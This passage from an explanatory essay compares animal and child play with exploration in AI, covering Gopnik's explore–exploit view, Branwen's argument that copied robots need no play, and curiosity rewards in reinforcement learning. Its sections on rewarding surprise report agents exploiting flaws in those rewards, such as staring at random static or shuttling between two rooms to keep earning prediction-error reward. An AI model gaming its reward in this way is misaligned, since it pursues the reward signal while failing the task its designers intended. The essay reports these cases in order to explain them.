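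The quality of play matters too. Stark, Ramkumar and Pellis (2021), in *Deficient Play-Derived Experiences in Juvenile Long Evans Rats*, paired playful rats with partners from a strain that plays little. The playful rats wrestled less and had fewer chances to turn a defence into an attack. Males and females missed out equally, so it is puzzling that the barrier had lasting effects only on males. *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* suggests that young rats need a minimum amount of turn-taking in their play fights. If meerkats also need only a minimum, Sharpe's pups may all have had enough turn-taking.

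Some of the evidence on flexibility comes from tasks in which the rewarded choice suddenly changes. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which isolated rats tended to persist with the old choice. An hour of play a day partly corrected this.

Pellis and colleagues think unpredictability is the key ingredient of play. In a play fight, a rat repeatedly loses control and recovers, and it has to judge whether a hard bite was an accident. They cite a related experiment on infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers. Monkeys whose mother moved around the cage on an irregular schedule later made fewer threats and approached others more readily than monkeys whose mother stayed still.

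An engineer can supply unpredictability without play, as XLand's program did by constantly changing the game and the landscape. The clearest effects in the rat studies were on social behaviour, so they give little reason to think that play is necessary for general intelligence. Even among rodents the benefits vary, and Pellis and colleagues note that other playful species don't gain the mental abilities that rats do.

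The evidence on play in children is mixed. St John Wallis and colleagues cite three experiments in which play improved children's ability to switch between rules, in one case after a single nine-minute session. But Knowable Magazine's *The puzzle of play* reports that researchers have found no definite long-term benefit of pretend play for intelligence, creativity or emotional control. Both findings could be right, because a gain from one nine-minute session may not last.

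### A protected time to explore

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik gives a broader account, in which play is one form of exploration. Someone choosing where to eat can exploit what she already knows by returning to a reliable restaurant, or explore by trying a new one that may be better. It usually makes sense to explore first, when there is most to learn and most time left to use what is learned. Children can explore because adults feed and protect them. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while human children take at least 15 years, even in foraging societies.

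The same choice arises when a learner searches for an explanation. If it accepts only small improvements to its current idea, it may never reach a much better idea that is very different. Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method that computer scientists named after the slow cooling of metal. In the standard version, the program always accepts a change that improves its solution, and accepts one that makes it worse by an amount Δ with probability

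e^(−Δ/T)

The "temperature" T starts high and gradually falls. If Δ is 1, the program accepts the worse solution about 90 per cent of the time when T is 10, but less than 1 per cent of the time when T is 0.2. The program therefore jumps around widely at first and less as T falls.

Gopnik's experiments suggest that children search more widely than adults. In one, placing some blocks on a machine earned a reward, while placing others led to a loss. The blocks that led to a loss were, for example, those that were both black and striped. After a single loss, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never discovered that black spotted ones were safe. Preschool children kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

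If Gopnik is right, any learner in a complicated world has good reason to explore, but childhood is only one way to arrange it. She gives the example of honeybees, whose scouts search for food while other workers gather it. She sees two advantages in childhood over this division of labour. Each individual explores as a child and benefits as an adult, so nobody benefits without having explored, and the adults who support exploring children are usually their relatives. Neither advantage matters much for copies of a program owned by one company, where one copy can explore for a thousand others.

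### The kitten and the catbot

The essayist Gwern Branwen builds on this difference in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He starts with a kitten that trips over its own paws while pouncing on imaginary prey. An adult that hunted so badly would starve, so the kitten has to learn while its mother still feeds it. Each generation has to learn again only because nobody can copy a trained adult's brain into a kitten, and because the cat genome can't hold everything an adult has learned.

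A robot cat, or "catbot", doesn't face this limit. Its makers can train one neural network and copy the weights into every new body. Bodies vary slightly, so the network must also adjust to differences such as a slightly stiff leg. Engineers can train it to do this by changing the simulated body and surroundings in every round, so that the real world is like one more variation. Branwen points to robots that have adapted within seconds after such training. If that isn't enough, all the catbots can send their experiences to a shared network that keeps learning. A new catbot needs minutes at most to become competent, compared with about half a year for a kitten.

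Branwen's opinion of curiosity is similar. He doesn't regard it as a basic part of intelligence, but as a behaviour that a learner acquires when it helps to earn reward. He expects it to emerge only if:

- the surroundings are new or unpredictable enough for the learner to discover something useful, but not so unpredictable that discoveries are worthless;
- the learner can turn what it discovers into reward, which a plant mostly can't;
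- it lives long enough for the discovery to repay the cost; and
- it can remember what it found.

He also lists cases in which an AI could do without curiosity. Existing data, such as videos of people doing foolish things, may already contain the answer. Training in simulation may be enough. A large fleet of robots may run into every important situation by accident, or a little randomness in their actions may produce enough variety.

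The fleet might even explore best if no single robot is curious. Suppose the shared network assigns a probability of 70 per cent to one theory and 30 per cent to its rival. The company could have 700 robots act as if the first theory were certainly true and 300 as if the second were. The network would then learn from the robots' successes and failures which theory was right.

Branwen's kitten is a poor example, since cats that grew up without toys still hunted well. But his argument doesn't depend on play being for practice. If play made animals flexible or sociable, copying the weights of a network with those qualities would still copy the qualities too. The argument fails only for benefits that each individual has to acquire for itself. It also doesn't explain how the first network acquires anything, which depends on how well artificial learners manage without curiosity.

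### Rewarding surprise

Reinforcement learning agents make little progress when rewards are rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) contrasts them with a three-year-old in a playground, who easily entertains herself even though nobody rewards her. Researchers have tried to give agents a similar motive by rewarding them when they encounter something surprising.

The agent learns a model that predicts what will happen next. Suppose it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, while its model, with weights θ, had predicted f(s, a; θ). The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that its reward should be the prediction error,

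r = ‖ f(s, a; θ) − s′ ‖

where the double bars stand for the distance between the prediction and what happened. Familiar places become predictable and stop paying, so the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a version of this reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, without showing them the score. In about three quarters of the Atari games, curious agents using one way of summarising the picture still scored more than agents acting at random. In *Breakout*, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the patterns of missing bricks become harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing sends the agent back to a wall it has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive. The researchers suspect that curiosity works well here partly because game designers are good at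 leading players from one new thing to the next, in which case the agent would be benefiting from human design even without seeing humans play.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw. A television showing random static is impossible to predict, so the agent can watch it forever and keep earning reward. A coin toss is a simpler example. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is ½, and the error is always ½, however many tosses the agent watches. If a door always opens, the agent soon learns to predict this and its error falls to zero. The agent therefore prefers the coin, even though watching more tosses won't improve its predictions.

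Schmidhuber's other proposal was to reward progress, the amount by which the error falls after the model learns from an event. This also has a weakness. After the coin lands heads, the model might change its prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. Its error on that toss falls by 0.05, but it is no better at predicting the next one. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead subtract the error that will remain after any amount of training:

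r = ‖ f(s, a; θ) − s′ ‖ − b(s, a)

A second network learns to estimate b, which should be ½ for the coin and 0 for the door. The agent then earns no reward for the coin, but it earns one for the door until it can predict it. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events, agents given this reward learned a more accurate model sooner than those using plain prediction error or two other methods. Estimating b may be harder in a world with more to look at.

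### A game with rare rewards

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to avoid deadly obstacles and find keys, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents another kind of curiosity reward in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each picture on the screen, and its error is the reward. The error is large for unfamiliar pictures, but the first network's output never depends on chance, so this reward avoids the problem with the coin.

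The table gives average scores in six games where rewards are hard to find. All the agents also received each game's ordinary rewards.

| Game | No curiosity reward | Reward for surprise about what happens next | Random-network reward | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
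| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a score later programs have far exceeded, came from a real case of the television problem. The researchers had made the game randomly repeat the agent's last action. An agent standing at the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next, so it kept going back and forth.

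These results fit Branwen's view that the value of curiosity depends on the surroundings. The random-network reward helped enormously in three of the games and little or not at all in the others. His substitutes for curiosity also work to some extent. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* once every few hundred thousand steps, which is few enough for a computer to play. Programs that learned from recordings of expert players matched or beat those experts, but their version of the game had no random repeats, so they may have memorised a sequence of moves.

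This kind of curiosity is also short-sighted. The first level has six locked doors and only four keys, each of which works once. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors, but the agent usually used them on doors that were easier to reach. It had too little incentive to give up a small discovery now for a larger one later.

Burda and colleagues found that once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser beams, which looks very much like play. They suggest that it did so because such dangerous moments were rare in its past experience. The behaviour helped nobody and was a side effect of the reward, not the result of a built-in wish to play, but an observer could easily mistake it for a need.

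### Competing with a copy

In self-play, an agent competes against copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. AlphaZero never holds back against its opponent, whereas a rat in a play fight does, and often puts itself at a disadvantage, because the fight stops being playful if one side always wins. By Burghardt's definition, self-play isn't play, because it fully serves the purpose the agent is training for.

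Animal play and self-play both involve well-matched partners. Young meerkats prefer playmates close to them in age, size and ability, and an agent in self-play faces a copy of itself, which is as good a match as it can have. Still, self-play requires only an opponent and a result, and would teach an agent little about taking turns. Two agents that Burda and colleagues trained to play *Pong* came closer to animal play. They were rewarded for surprise but not for winning, and they learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth.

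### Who explores first

The copied weights and shared data that Branwen describes depend on earlier exploration. Before any catbot can inherit the skill of pouncing, some network has to pounce badly many times, in simulation or in reality. If the data come from people instead, then people did the exploring. This is consistent with Branwen's claim that most robots could do without play.

Language-model agents get so much human experience from pretraining that they don't have to begin by clicking at random, as Karpathy's early web agent did, but they still need ways to go beyond that experience. The puzzle-setting model of Zhao and colleagues (2025) has something close to a curiosity reward, because it gets the most reward for puzzles it seldom solves. That rule alone would not protect it from the television problem, since a puzzle it could solve only by a lucky guess would keep earning a high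 reward. But the programs in its puzzles always give the same output for the same input, so there is at least an answer to work out.

Branwen proposes a much more wasteful kind of exploration in *AI Daydreaming*. One model would look for unobvious connections between things in the system's memory, and another would throw out the worthless ones. The rest would go back into memory as material for further ideas. He thinks the search might use most of the system's computing power, and that having new ideas may require this. The proposal is close to what Gopnik calls a high-temperature search. It is also consistent with Branwen's doubts about curiosity, because engineers would schedule the search and the model would need no urge to do it.

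Some exploration has to happen after training. The language models that controlled Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid had to use practice attempts to find out what worked. A household robot can't have learned in training where the fuse box is in a house that no robot has visited. It has to search for it, but it can do that without playmates, a long childhood or a desire to play.

A robot that looks after children, by contrast, would have to let a child win at the right times and distinguish a playful shove from an angry one. The rat experiments suggest that animals learn such skills by playing, and the robot's makers might well train it through games. But it would need those games because its job includes playing with children, and a robot that repairs fuse boxes could skip them.
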